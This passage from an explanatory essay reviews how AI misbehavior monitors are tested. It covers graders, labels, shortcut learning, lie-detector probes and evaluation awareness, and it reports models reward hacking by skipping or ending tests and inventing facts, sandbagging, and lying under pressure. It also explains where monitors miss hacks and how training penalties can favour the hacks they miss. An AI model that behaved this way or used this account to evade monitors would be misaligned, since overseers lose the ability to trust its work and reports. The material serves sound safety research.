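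In the other experiment, METR produced four versions of the reasoning that were harder to follow: one shorter, one vaguer, one in a mixture of languages, and one full of irrelevant remarks. Monitors did about as well on these as on the originals, which suggests they don't rely on exact wording. But for the vaguer version, METR prompted the editing model to keep anything the agent said about sabotage or refusal, so this tested whether monitors can recognize a stated intention in unclear prose, not how they handle reasoning that leaves the intention out.

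METR describes many of the prompted examples in MALT as obvious, and says the monitors' accuracy on the dataset may overstate their performance if models can learn to hide their intentions better. It regards a strong score on MALT as neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

### Keeping the attacks that work

Some attempts to produce an attack fail because the model refuses, misunderstands or does the task honestly. A tester who left these in the test set would count them as misses by the monitor. Testers usually remove them with an automatic grader, typically another language model, that keeps only the successes, so the test set reflects the grader's judgment of what counts as an attack.

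A grader can also remove the hacks that a monitor would miss, which are the most important ones to test. Before human review, Deshpande and colleagues used automatic checks to make a first selection of conversations, based on how realistic each one was and how detectable its hack was. The human reviewers then accepted about 81% of what they saw, and rejected more from subjective categories such as needlessly complex code. Undetectable hacks are of little use in a dataset that needs reliable labels, but selecting for detectability will tend to raise the measured recall.

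Graders can also misjudge whether an attack succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied four open models' responses to harmful requests, some of them disguised by automated attacks. An automatic grader judged 6,642 of the responses harmful, but human labelers agreed on only 1,437 of those, or 22%. The labelers counted a response as harmful if the model at least partly complied, even if its information was wrong, so the low figure doesn't come from requiring that the advice work.

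The researchers then tested four other automatic graders on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. For responses by Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of one grader, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. Another grader had already judged every response in the sample to be a successful attack, so the sample left out the plain refusals that any grader would get right. The study shows that graders do badly at separating real successes from another grader's mistakes, but their accuracy on all responses would be much higher.

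That narrower finding still matters for a test set, because adding a second grader is the obvious way to correct the first one's errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that agreement among graders did not reliably indicate that they were right. For some kinds of request, they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. HackBench relies on this sort of agreement. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked each inserted hack, and people settled the cases where the models disagreed. This process would not have sent a person any error that both models made.

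Repeated attempts make the problem worse. One attack in the study sends up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the grader passes any response, so even a small grader error rate will produce an apparent success. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the grader's mistakes and the lowest afterwards.

A grader's errors can make a monitor's measured recall too low or too high. Suppose a tester keeps 100 attacks that a grader has passed, but only 22 of them really succeeded. If the monitor flags 90% of the real successes and 10% of the others, its measured recall will be about 28% instead of the true 90%. Now suppose the monitor makes the same mistakes as the grader, and flags 50% of the real successes but 90% of the others. Its measured recall will be about 81%, although it misses half of the real successes. Overestimates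 like this are more likely when the grader and the monitor are similar models.

The share of false successes will vary widely with the attack, the grader and the model under attack, so 22% isn't a general estimate. The study also doesn't show how many real successes the first grader rejected, because people labeled only the responses it passed. A similar monitor could also fail to catch those missing attacks.

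METR avoided part of this problem by counting a transcript as misbehavior if the agent attempted the behavior, whether or not it succeeded. This keeps clumsy failures in the set, and these failures may be easier to notice than competent sabotage. METR reasoned that success is hard to define for many kinds of sandbagging, and that failed attempts may be an early warning.

### What the labels measure

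The meaning of a score depends on what the labels mark. HackBench labels individual commands, so its scores measure how well a monitor picks out the hacking commands in a transcript. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, identified 72.6% of the hacking commands in the average transcript (recall), and 69.7% of the commands it selected were hacks (precision). Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision and is high only when both are high, averaged 64.9.

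None of these is a catch rate for whole transcripts. A monitor that finds one of two hacking commands scores 50% for recall, even though a reviewer would have received an alert. All 169 transcripts contain a hack, so HackBench also can't be used to measure the false positive rate on honest runs.

Li and colleagues' results table gives averages over the whole set, without separating natural hacks from inserted ones. Because 128 of the 169 transcripts were edited, the average is a poor guide to recall on the natural ones. The published average for Claude Opus 5 is compatible with recall of 50% on the natural hacks and about 80% on the inserted ones, but also with 90% on the natural hacks and about 67% on the inserted ones. The dataset contains evidence on whether recall on inserted hacks predicts recall on natural ones, but readers can't get it from the published table.

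Deshpande and colleagues report that the best model on TRACE, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% when it saw one conversation at a time and 63% when it could compare several. They define the detection rate as an F1 score averaged over the hacked and harmless classes, so it doesn't measure recall, although they describe the 63% as the share of hacks detected. On TRACE's mix of conversations, a monitor could score 45% by catching only about one hack in eight with no false alarms, or by catching every hack but also flagging 89% of the harmless conversations.

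Comparison may have improved results because seeing honest work beside a hack helps a model notice what is wrong, as Deshpande and colleagues argue. It may also have helped the model notice that some conversations came from a different prompt, whose demands for thorough testing and honest reporting shaped the whole conversation. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Monitors' scores on MALT depend on which transcripts METR left out. When METR tested how well monitors detected reward hacking, it removed transcripts that showed other kinds of misbehavior, and it did the same for sandbagging. Including them lowered performance, especially for reward hacking, because monitors tended to flag one kind of misbehavior as the other. Removing them was reasonable because METR wanted to know whether monitors could distinguish misbehavior from harmless work, but it made the classification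 easier.

### When staged deception isn't deception

Deception is harder to label than a reward hack, because the label depends on the model's beliefs and aims as well as its actions. Smith and colleagues study strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to achieve some outcome. They argue that staged examples often have three other explanations.

Deceptive behavior can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without having any view of what they think. Similarly, researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model may have learned only a response to the name, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. A single transcript can't show that the behavior is strategic. A researcher would have to vary the situation and see whether the model adjusts to what the other party believes.

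Another explanation is role play. Smith and colleagues examined MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie and checks their answers against facts they learned in training or were given. They showed models its system prompts and asked whether such prompts were likely to occur in real deployment. The larger and newer models rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts written by real developers. Because that question itself hints that the prompts may be artificial, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess each prompt writer's job. It often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones.

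The role was also often easy to interrupt. When told to stop role playing and describe itself, Gemini almost always gave its real identity. This is evidence that it had been acting a part, but doesn't prove that it was aware of the fiction while it answered. If it was, its false statements resemble an actor's lines, which aren't meant to fool the person who asked for them.

The third possibility is that the prompt has changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They then found it very difficult to get Gemini to say it was anything else without strong contrary evidence or prompts resembling a jailbreak. The effect was weaker when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself. If it did, a tester who labeled Gemini's answers as lies because it answers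 differently without the prompt would be mislabeling honest mistakes.

An instruction can also make a model appear to lie. In one test, the user asked a multiple-choice question about a dangerous subject, said that a correct answer would help them do harm, and demanded a single-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. A test that recorded only the letter would count this as deception, even though the model had told the user that the answer was deliberately wrong.

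How much these objections matter depends on the monitor. If the goal is to stop sabotage, we can reasonably expect a monitor to flag a sabotaged file whether the agent intended the sabotage or was following a prompt. METR's prompted runs can test this, provided the sabotage is realistic. But a probe reads the model's internal state. If acting a part and intending to deceive look different inside the model, good recall on one may not be evidence of good recall on the other. The same is true of a prompted monitor that looks for signs of intent in the reasoning.

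### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. The first is to look for statements that the model knows to be false, regardless of why it made them. Examples are easier to produce, and such a monitor should catch many strategic lies. But the tester must still know what the model believes, so a reflex, a role or a changed belief can still make the label wrong. The monitor would also miss deception that uses no false statements. For example, the model that slanted its summaries of loan applications might have misled its reader without saying anything untrue.

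A second approach takes labels from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, the label is usually in little doubt, and Smith and colleagues accept this as sound for current models. They note that the most sophisticated examples of deception they know of all involve written reasoning. But this approach labels deception as harmless whenever the model doesn't write down its intention. A monitor could then score perfectly by detecting written intentions, and the test wouldn't measure how it handles deception without them. The edited reasoning introduces the same weakness into MALT.

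Fine-tuning initially seemed more promising to Smith and colleagues. Training a model to lie more often may only give it a new reflex, so they also considered training it on documents that describe an invented fact as true. If the model came to believe the fact, a tester would know when it was lying about it. But this training sometimes fails to implant the belief, and the tester has to check whether it worked with the same unreliable methods used to check any other model's beliefs. Checking is even harder if researchers also train the model to conceal its beliefs. Smith and colleagues see some promise in beliefs that affect behavior in other ways. For example, a model that has learned to think the user is a woman may adapt its advice to a woman even while it refuses to say what it thinks the user's gender is.

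The fourth workaround is to study misbehavior that arises without staging, particularly in agents. An agent can act against what it says, which is better evidence of deception than two conflicting statements. This approach addresses the worry about role play more directly than the others do. But behavior in a natural setting has more possible explanations, and most cases may be reflexes learned in training. In November 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that current models did not deceive strategically in such settings. They still consider natural misbehavior a useful target for monitors, because developers want to catch it whatever its cause.

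Finally, a developer can hope that a monitor built on simple cases will also work on strategic deception. This kind of generalization has often worked elsewhere in machine learning, and Smith and colleagues don't predict that it will fail here. They object that nobody could show that it worked without labeled examples of strategic deception, which were missing in the first place. A developer would need that evidence when deciding whether to pause a deployment because of a monitor's alarm.

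Their overall judgment that the workarounds help but don't solve the problem seems right for deception monitors. It is a weaker criticism of tests for reward hacking or sabotage, where the outcome can often determine the correct label. The more serious concern for those tests is whether staged examples look different from real ones.

### Tests that look like tests

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. On a set of labeled prompts, the probe's AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters.

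They then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that researchers use to study deception. It classified as tests all the prompts in a set about insider trading, 94% of those in a set about sandbagging, and 81% of the role-play prompts. The figure was only 37% for the fourth set, which briefly describes more realistic situations. Ordinary instructions, included for comparison, received clearly different scores from most of the deception prompts.

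The deception sets also differed internally. In some of them, another model had written both a deceptive and an honest version of the conversation, and the probe tended to rate the deceptive versions as more test-like. Nguyen and colleagues call this finding preliminary. If it holds up, how test-like a conversation looks is related to its label, and a monitor could use that as a shortcut.

The probe may be detecting a prompt's format rather than its purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) found that a probe trained in a common way, with benchmark questions as the tests and real user messages as ordinary use, had mostly learned what a benchmark question looks like. When she had a model rewrite user messages in that format, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests, but it classified none of a set of conversational test prompts as tests. After she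 trained it on examples in which format and purpose varied separately, it classified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages as tests and recognized all of the conversational test prompts.

This weakens the claim that such probes reveal whether a model knows it is being tested. The problem applies less directly to Nguyen and colleagues' probe, which was trained on simpler contrasting pairs, although they too noticed that more structured prompts tended to be classified as tests. A later study, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), tried to reduce the problem by building its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched for style, length and topic.

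Whichever side of this dispute is right, a test set of staged deception may be misleading. If the probe responds to the model's internal representation of being tested, the model may behave differently in the test than in real use. If the probe responds only to format, then format separates staged deception from ordinary prompts, and a monitor can respond to it too.

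## Monitors that recognize the source of the data instead of the misbehavior

Network security has a well-documented case of detectors responding to marks like these. In 1999 MIT Lincoln Laboratory, funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, tested programs that watch network traffic for attacks. Real traffic contains private emails and passwords, so the laboratory simulated an Air Force network, ran attacks on it and recorded the results. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, found that seven unrelated attacks had "time to live" values of 253 or 126, which never appeared in the attack-free traffic used for training.

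Time to live is a counter that makes lost packets expire, and it has nothing to do with whether a packet is hostile. It was one lower in many of the attacks than in the ordinary simulated traffic. Mahoney and Chan believe this happened because the laboratory generated the attacks and the ordinary traffic on different physical machines. FKIE-CAD's *DARPA'98 Intrusion Detection Program*, a guide to the previous year's data, describes the same pattern there, with ordinary packets usually at 127 or 254.

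To find out how much such marks could help a detector, Mahoney and Chan built one that should not have worked. It checked one byte of each packet that opened a connection and raised an alarm if that byte had a value not seen in training. When it checked the third byte of the sender's address, it caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the original evaluation had caught 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms.

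Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector worked because the simulated network's traffic was too uniform. Only 29 outside addresses opened connections during the attack-free weeks, while a real university server received connections from 24,924. When Mahoney and Chan mixed the server's traffic into the recordings, the detector detected no attacks.

More serious detectors also did much worse. One that learns rules from normal traffic caught 87 attacks before real traffic was mixed in and 30 afterwards. Mahoney and Chan judged whether each detection relied on something plausibly connected with the attack. Implausible detections fell from 38 to 5, and plausible ones from 49 to 25, so marks of the simulation account for a little over half of the lost detections. Real traffic also produces more false alarms, which forces a stricter threshold and can make the detector miss attacks it had recognized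 for good reasons. The real traffic all came from one server, so the size of the drop may be different elsewhere.

### How a shortcut survives a random split

The detectors that Mahoney and Chan tested looked for departures from normal traffic rather than learning from labeled attacks. Many attacks stood out only because the simulated traffic was so uniform. A monitor trained on labeled attacks and harmless cases can directly learn a mark of the data's source.

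Suppose a developer collects 1,000 attacks from one source and 1,000 harmless transcripts from another. Every attack contains an incidental detail, a date format that the attack generator always uses, and no harmless transcript contains it. A genuine sign of misbehavior appears in 90% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless transcripts. Training favors the date format because it separates the two groups better, a problem known as shortcut learning.

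The developer then checks the monitor in the usual way, by training it on a random half of the transcripts and testing it on the other half. The table compares a monitor that uses only the mark with one that uses only the genuine sign. The numbers are made up.

| What the monitor uses | Recall on the random test half | False positive rate on that half | Recall on attacks from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
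| The mark | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The genuine sign | 90% | 5% | 90% |

A random split makes the useless monitor look better than it is, because it puts attacks from the same source in both the training and test sets. The mark of that source then predicts the label as well in testing as it did in training. A random split can expose a monitor that has memorized individual transcripts, but not one that has learned to recognize their source. Collecting more transcripts from the same two sources doesn't fix this.

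Live traffic may not reveal the problem, because a monitor that relies on the mark will raise few alarms on transcripts that lack it. A trained monitor usually combines many features, some of which track the misbehavior itself, so its recall on new attacks will fall, but not to zero.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies this ambiguity in probes trained to tell whether something is true. In the training contexts, the true answer was always the one the model was supposed to give, so a probe that detects the prescribed answer fits the data as well as one that detects truth. The activations still contained information about truth, and a probe trained on a mixture of contexts, including some where the true and prescribed answers differed, recovered it with an AUROC of 1.000 in the final layer of the main model. But this required a larger training set with labeled examples from the contexts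 where the answers differed. A developer whose attacks all come from one source doesn't have the equivalent examples.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

A developer with several sources can check for shortcuts by keeping one source out of training. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden information, and prompt injections (instructions planted in a document or tool output to hijack an agent). Fomin trained probes on the activations of several open models to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones.

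The procedure is called leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. With K datasets D₁ to D_K, the tester:

1. leaves out one dataset, Dᵢ, and trains a classifier on all the others;
2. runs that classifier on every prompt in Dᵢ;
3. repeats this for each dataset, so that every prompt gets a score from a classifier that saw nothing else from its dataset;
4. calculates performance for each dataset and for all the scores together.

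Fomin merged two very similar datasets for this test, leaving 17. For comparison, he used ordinary cross-validation, which divides the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. With a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996, and leaving out whole datasets gave 0.912. Across four models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

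The effect on recall is easier to see in single datasets. Mosscap, for example, consists entirely of attempts to make a model reveal a password. The probe caught 99.5% of Mosscap's official test prompts when it had trained on other Mosscap prompts, but 79.4% when Fomin left Mosscap out of the training data. The false positive rate also rose, from 0.8% to 17.4% on a collection of office emails from Enron.

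Recall on a new dataset was also hard to predict. The probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench when trained on HarmBench, but only 43% of those in HarmBench when trained on AdvBench. It caught 99% of the prompt injections in the InjecAgent dataset, but a probe on the much smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of them.

Some of the fall in the overall AUROC may come from how Fomin combined the results. A different classifier scored each dataset, and the classifiers' scores may not be on the same scale. This can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC was also poor within some individual datasets, where one classifier scored everything. Across the six datasets containing both malicious and harmless prompts, it ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

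Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only examples of a particular kind of attack. The probe may then fail because the attack is new to it, not because it learned a shortcut. Fomin's test doesn't fully separate these causes. Leaving out entire categories of attack instead of single datasets lowered the AUROC by another 2.8 points, so unfamiliar attacks do matter. Both causes make the cross-validation figure too high as a prediction of real recall.

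Single-label datasets make shortcuts especially easy. Six of the 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognizing any of these datasets was enough to know the label. But accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five of the mixed datasets when Fomin left them out. Including harmless cases in every dataset therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, because the harmless and malicious prompts within a dataset may come from different processes that can each leave identifiable patterns in the text.

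### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin also tried to identify the shortcuts. He used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept. A classifier built on these features gives each one a coefficient, positive if the feature counts toward "malicious" and negative if it counts toward "harmless".

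Let wⱼ be the coefficient of feature j when the classifier trains on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its coefficient when the classifier trains without dataset i. The feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Retention is the share of a feature's coefficient that remains after leaving out the dataset that matters most to it. Suppose the coefficient is 2.0 with all the data, 0.4 without one particular dataset, and about 1.9 when any other single dataset is left out. The feature's retention is 0.4/2.0, or 0.2, so most of its apparent value came from that one dataset. A negative retention means that the coefficient changes sign when the most important dataset is left out.

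Fomin examined the 50 features with the largest coefficients and classified a feature as a shortcut if its retention was at most 0.5. Llama 3.1 8B had 14 shortcuts (28%) and Gemma 3 27B had 22 (44%). The cutoff is arbitrary, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the Llama figure from 14% to 56%.

Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were about as common in harmless prompts as in malicious ones. The other six were clearly more common in malicious prompts, so simply comparing the two classes would have made them look like real signs of an attack. The coefficient of one of these six fell to 3% of its full value when a single dataset was left out.

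Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant to misbehavior. If only one dataset contains attacks through tool outputs, a feature that correctly recognizes such attacks will lose much of its coefficient when that dataset is missing. The 28% and 44% figures are better understood as the share of important features that depend heavily on one dataset, whether or not they track misbehavior.

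One result also counts against the idea that these particular features cause the gap. When Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama classifier, the average AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. He does not claim that the shortcuts he identified explain the loss of performance.

A separate classifier could tell which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% using the raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Fomin then removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identified the dataset. The probe's performance on new datasets fell by 1.75 points overall, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Performance should have improved if the probe had been using those 16 directions only as shortcuts. The effect varied by dataset, with accuracy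 rising by 21 points on one dataset of email attacks and falling by 34 on InjecAgent. The same directions seem to carry information about both the source and the attack, so removing information about the source also removes some about the attack.

Removing those directions was one of seven standard remedies that Fomin tried. He also gave small datasets more weight (in two ways), balanced the categories of attack, balanced the two classes, deleted the shortcut features on Gemma, and penalized the classifier during training if its internal features revealed which dataset an example came from. The effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. He didn't try every setting, so one of these methods might work better with different settings. But a developer shouldn't assume that a standard correction will make up for having too few sources.

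### Detecting the model instead of the lie

One source a monitor can learn to recognize is the model that wrote the transcript. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested probes as sandbagging detectors, after training them on embeddings (numerical summaries) of deceptive and honest text. The probes caught 89% of the sandbagging (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%) when the test text came from a mixture of models, but 2% (0% to 8%) when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model.

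The researchers confirmed the cause by giving the probes honest text from two different models. The probes still separated the two groups with high accuracy even though there were no lies to detect, so they had learned to tell the models apart. In METR's MALT dataset, too, the prompted sandbagging comes from different models than nearly all the reviewed harmless runs.

Lin and colleagues found a related problem in trusted monitoring, where a model that developers trust rates how suspicious another model's output is. The ratings largely followed whether the answer was right, with a correlation of −0.66. A sandbagging model gives wrong answers, but so does a model trying its best on a question that is too hard for it. If the test set compares deliberate mistakes with correct answers, a monitor can do well just by spotting mistakes, so a fair test would compare deliberate mistakes with honest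 ones.

Sandbagging does leave traces in the text, even though the probes missed nearly all of it. Lin and colleagues also tried a method that compares a model's answers across contexts, and it caught 67% of the sandbagging at a 5% false positive rate. *Same Question, Different Lies* explains that a model that can't answer a question tends to be confused in the same way however the question is worded, while a model that is pretending has to choose how to look weak, and its choices tend to vary. The method needs no labeled examples of sandbagging, so it can't learn which model the bad examples came from.

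### Lies that the models told themselves

Another way to keep a detector from using the model's identity as a clue is to collect both the lies and the truthful answers from the model it will monitor. Researchers call such examples on-policy. Many earlier test sets used lies written by a person or another model, and some researchers hoped that detectors trained on them failed elsewhere because those lies were artificial.

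Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this hope in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which they wrote for Anthropic. They collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. They first asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then asked again under some kind of pressure. If the two answers contradicted each other, they treated the second as a candidate lie, and GPT-5 reviewed it with full information about the case. The lies included false statements on behalf of a client, denials of the model's own abilities, agreement with a user's mistaken opinion, and made-up explanations for an answer.

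The researchers then fine-tuned models from the Gemma 3 family to judge whether they had lied in a transcript. They trained on half of the types of lie and tested on both halves, using equal numbers of lies and truthful answers. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types included in training. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the same models without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a wider mixture of lies brought performance on new types up to the level on trained types.

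The detectors did better on new lies that looked like the ones in training. A detector trained on one setting where models denied having an ability also worked well on deliberately bad chess moves, and detectors for agreement with the user worked reasonably well on other versions of that behavior. But training on false factual statements didn't help with role play, and detectors trained on other lies could hardly detect sandbagging.

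Their published examples suggest how this could happen. In the chess setting, the lying model has been told that it will be deleted if its rating goes above 1200, while the truthful model has been told that it is a strong player. Both answers come from the same model, but the prompts introduce differences other than lying, so a detector can do well by recognizing the threat without learning anything about lying.

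Hopkins and colleagues offer other explanations. The supposed lie may be a reflex, or the role may have changed what the model believes; both explanations follow Smith and colleagues' objections to staged deception. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may not know why it gave an answer. In one setting, the model chooses a wrong option because there is a star beside it, then justifies the choice without mentioning the star. If the part of the computation that writes the explanation has no access to the star's effect, training the model to report its lies can't teach it to report that this justification is false.

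Label errors may account for some of the lost performance, since they would lower even a perfect detector's score. GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of the original labels, and the researchers say they find it hard to trust even the corrected ones. But label errors don't easily explain why performance was so much better on familiar types, unless the detectors had also learned the labels' mistakes.

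This is good evidence that using a model's own outputs isn't enough to make a test set representative. On-policy examples are still useful for ruling out the failure that Lin and colleagues found. The result is limited to one kind of monitor, fine-tuned by adjusting only a small number of added weights, and to controlled settings rather than misbehavior in real use.

### Why an earlier probe did so well

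A 2025 result seems to point the other way. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on simple examples from Llama 3.3 70B. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other used short role-play scenarios. They tested the probes in more realistic settings, including ones where the model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROC for separating honest from deceptive responses was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

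The test settings were different from the training data, so a random split can't explain these figures. They show that a detector trained on simple lies can sometimes recognize more complicated ones. They aren't directly comparable with Hopkins and colleagues' 0.70 to 0.75, because the two studies used different models, methods and lies.

The 1% false positive rate was measured on chats unrelated to deception, while the deceptive responses came from scenarios built around it. A probe that partly recognized such scenarios would rarely flag ordinary chats and would still catch most of the deceptive responses, but it might also flag many honest responses in the same scenarios. The high AUROC limits how common those false positives could be. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues thought the probes were promising but not good enough to be a robust defense.

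*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens in harmless chats, although the probe judges a response by its average score over all its tokens. When the researchers set the threshold with average scores instead, recall on the role-play set fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction did not change the ranking of the responses, so it is separate from the question of shortcuts, but it shows how much a recall figure can depend on a detail of the threshold.

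They then tested the same kind of probe, trained anew for each model, on two kinds of lie. For the first, they used prompts to instruct or pressure the models to give false answers to trivia questions. For the second, they fine-tuned models to have a secret, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of honest answers correctly left unflagged, and for which 0.5 is chance. The probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on the prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained ones. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but a threshold based on ordinary chat barely separated them.

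Cooney and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning explained the probe's failure on the secret about gender. They gave an ordinary model the same secret through a prompt, and the probe again performed at chance, so the kind of lie was enough to cause this probe to fail even without fine-tuning. Another probe, trained on the model's answer to the question "did you lie?", did well on the prompted version (0.85) and worse on the trained one, so fine-tuning probably did matter there. A developer who had tested only on trivia would have seen similar scores for both probes and had no warning of either failure.

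### Do prompted monitors avoid the problem?

A prompted monitor doesn't train on the developer's labeled examples, so it can't learn from them which source goes with which label. This may be one reason large prompted models did so well in Hopkins and colleagues' study. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, far above the fine-tuned Gemma detectors on new types of lie. The models generally did better when asked whether "the assistant" in a transcript had lied than when asked about their own behavior. Smaller prompted models did much worse. Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the prompt and the lie, and even smaller ones were close to chance.

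Part of the high score may reflect easy cases. In some settings the system prompt explicitly instructed the model to lie, which is trivial to catch for a monitor that can read the prompt. The final labels also came from GPT-5, and another large language model may give the same labels in borderline cases even when GPT-5 is wrong.

Cooney and colleagues' results have a similar weakness. They prompted GPT-5.5 Pro to act as a monitor that could read the models' reasoning but not the system prompt. Its balanced accuracy on the trained lies was 0.82, the best of the four detectors. But the researchers had kept only lies where the model's reasoning clearly showed that it believed something else, which favors any monitor that reads the reasoning.

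Trained monitors can also outperform prompted ones. Fomin compared his probe with Llama 3.1 8B, prompted in four ways to look for malicious instructions hidden in documents. The four versions caught between 11% and 93% of them, but the one that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless prompts. The best usable version caught 46% at a 3.5% false positive rate, while the probe caught 68% at about the same false positive rate, even on datasets it had not trained on.

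Choosing between prompts can also reintroduce shortcuts. A developer who writes twenty prompts and keeps the one with the highest recall on a test set is fitting the monitor to that set, even though no weights change. If the attacks in the set all contain a statement of intent, the best-scoring prompt may be the one that tells the monitor to look for such statements. The monitor then relies on the same kind of shortcut it would have learned in training, and the developer needs attacks from a source that wasn't used to choose the prompt to detect the problem.

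## Catch rates on exploits that arise in real training

Hacks in a real training run arise without a tester designing them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If a flaw in the scoring lets a hack score as high as a real solution, training reinforces both.

### How training selects hacks

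Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on coding problems with such a flaw. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests earned another 3. The model could also get the 3 points by replacing the function that ran the tests. It made 16 attempts at each problem, and training compared them using a quantity called the advantage:

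advantage = (score − average of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that on a hard problem, 15 honest attempts compile but fail the tests, and one attempt hacks. The average score is about 0.69, the standard deviation is about 0.73, and the hack's advantage is 3.9. On an easier problem, where eight attempts succeed honestly, seven fail and one hacks, the hack's advantage is only 0.9, and each of the eight honest solutions has the same advantage.

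The results fit this arithmetic. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in every run on the hardest set of problems. On the easiest set, it learned to hack in only 60% of runs, and hacking began about 70 training steps later.

The flaw can be ordinary. In another environment, the model wrote short biographies and earned points for accuracy, detail and quality. When Wong and colleagues doubled the points for detail, the model learned to invent facts. Its average detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of its claims that a checker could support fell from 23% to 11%.

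How often each kind of hack occurs depends on the flaws in the environment and how hard the tasks are, not on a tester's list of hacks.

Developers sometimes use a monitor during training and subtract points when it flags an attempt, which changes the hacks that pay. In the coding environment the penalty was 3 points, and honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking took off. If the monitor catches a hack with probability r and flags honest attempts with probability f, the average scores are

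hack: 3.5 − 3r

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 3f = 1.55 − 3f

Wong and colleagues work out the case where r is 90% and f is 10%. A hack then earns 0.8 points on average, less than the 1.25 for an honest attempt. But a monitor's recall usually differs between kinds of hack. If it catches 90% of one kind and 30% of another, the second kind earns 2.6 points on average, more than twice as much as an honest attempt. Training will then make the first kind rarer and the second more common. If the two kinds are equally common at first, recall will fall from 60% toward 30% even though nobody has changed the monitor.

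### Two hacks in a frontier training run

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) reported recall on hacks from the training of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. The model had to add features to code so that all the tests passed. It found two hacks that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests.

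The researchers prompted GPT-4o to monitor the run as it happened. They compared a version that read everything with one that read only the model's actions and final outputs, not its written reasoning.

| Hack | Recall without the reasoning | Recall with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both together | 60% | 95% |

When the monitor could not see the model's reasoning, its recall on one hack was twice its recall on the other, although both came from the same model in the same run. The combined recall of 60% is what an equal mix of the two would give. If four in five hacks had been the kind with lower recall, it would have been 48%. The mix changed during training because the developers fixed each flaw after noticing it, and the hack that exploited it quickly became rare.

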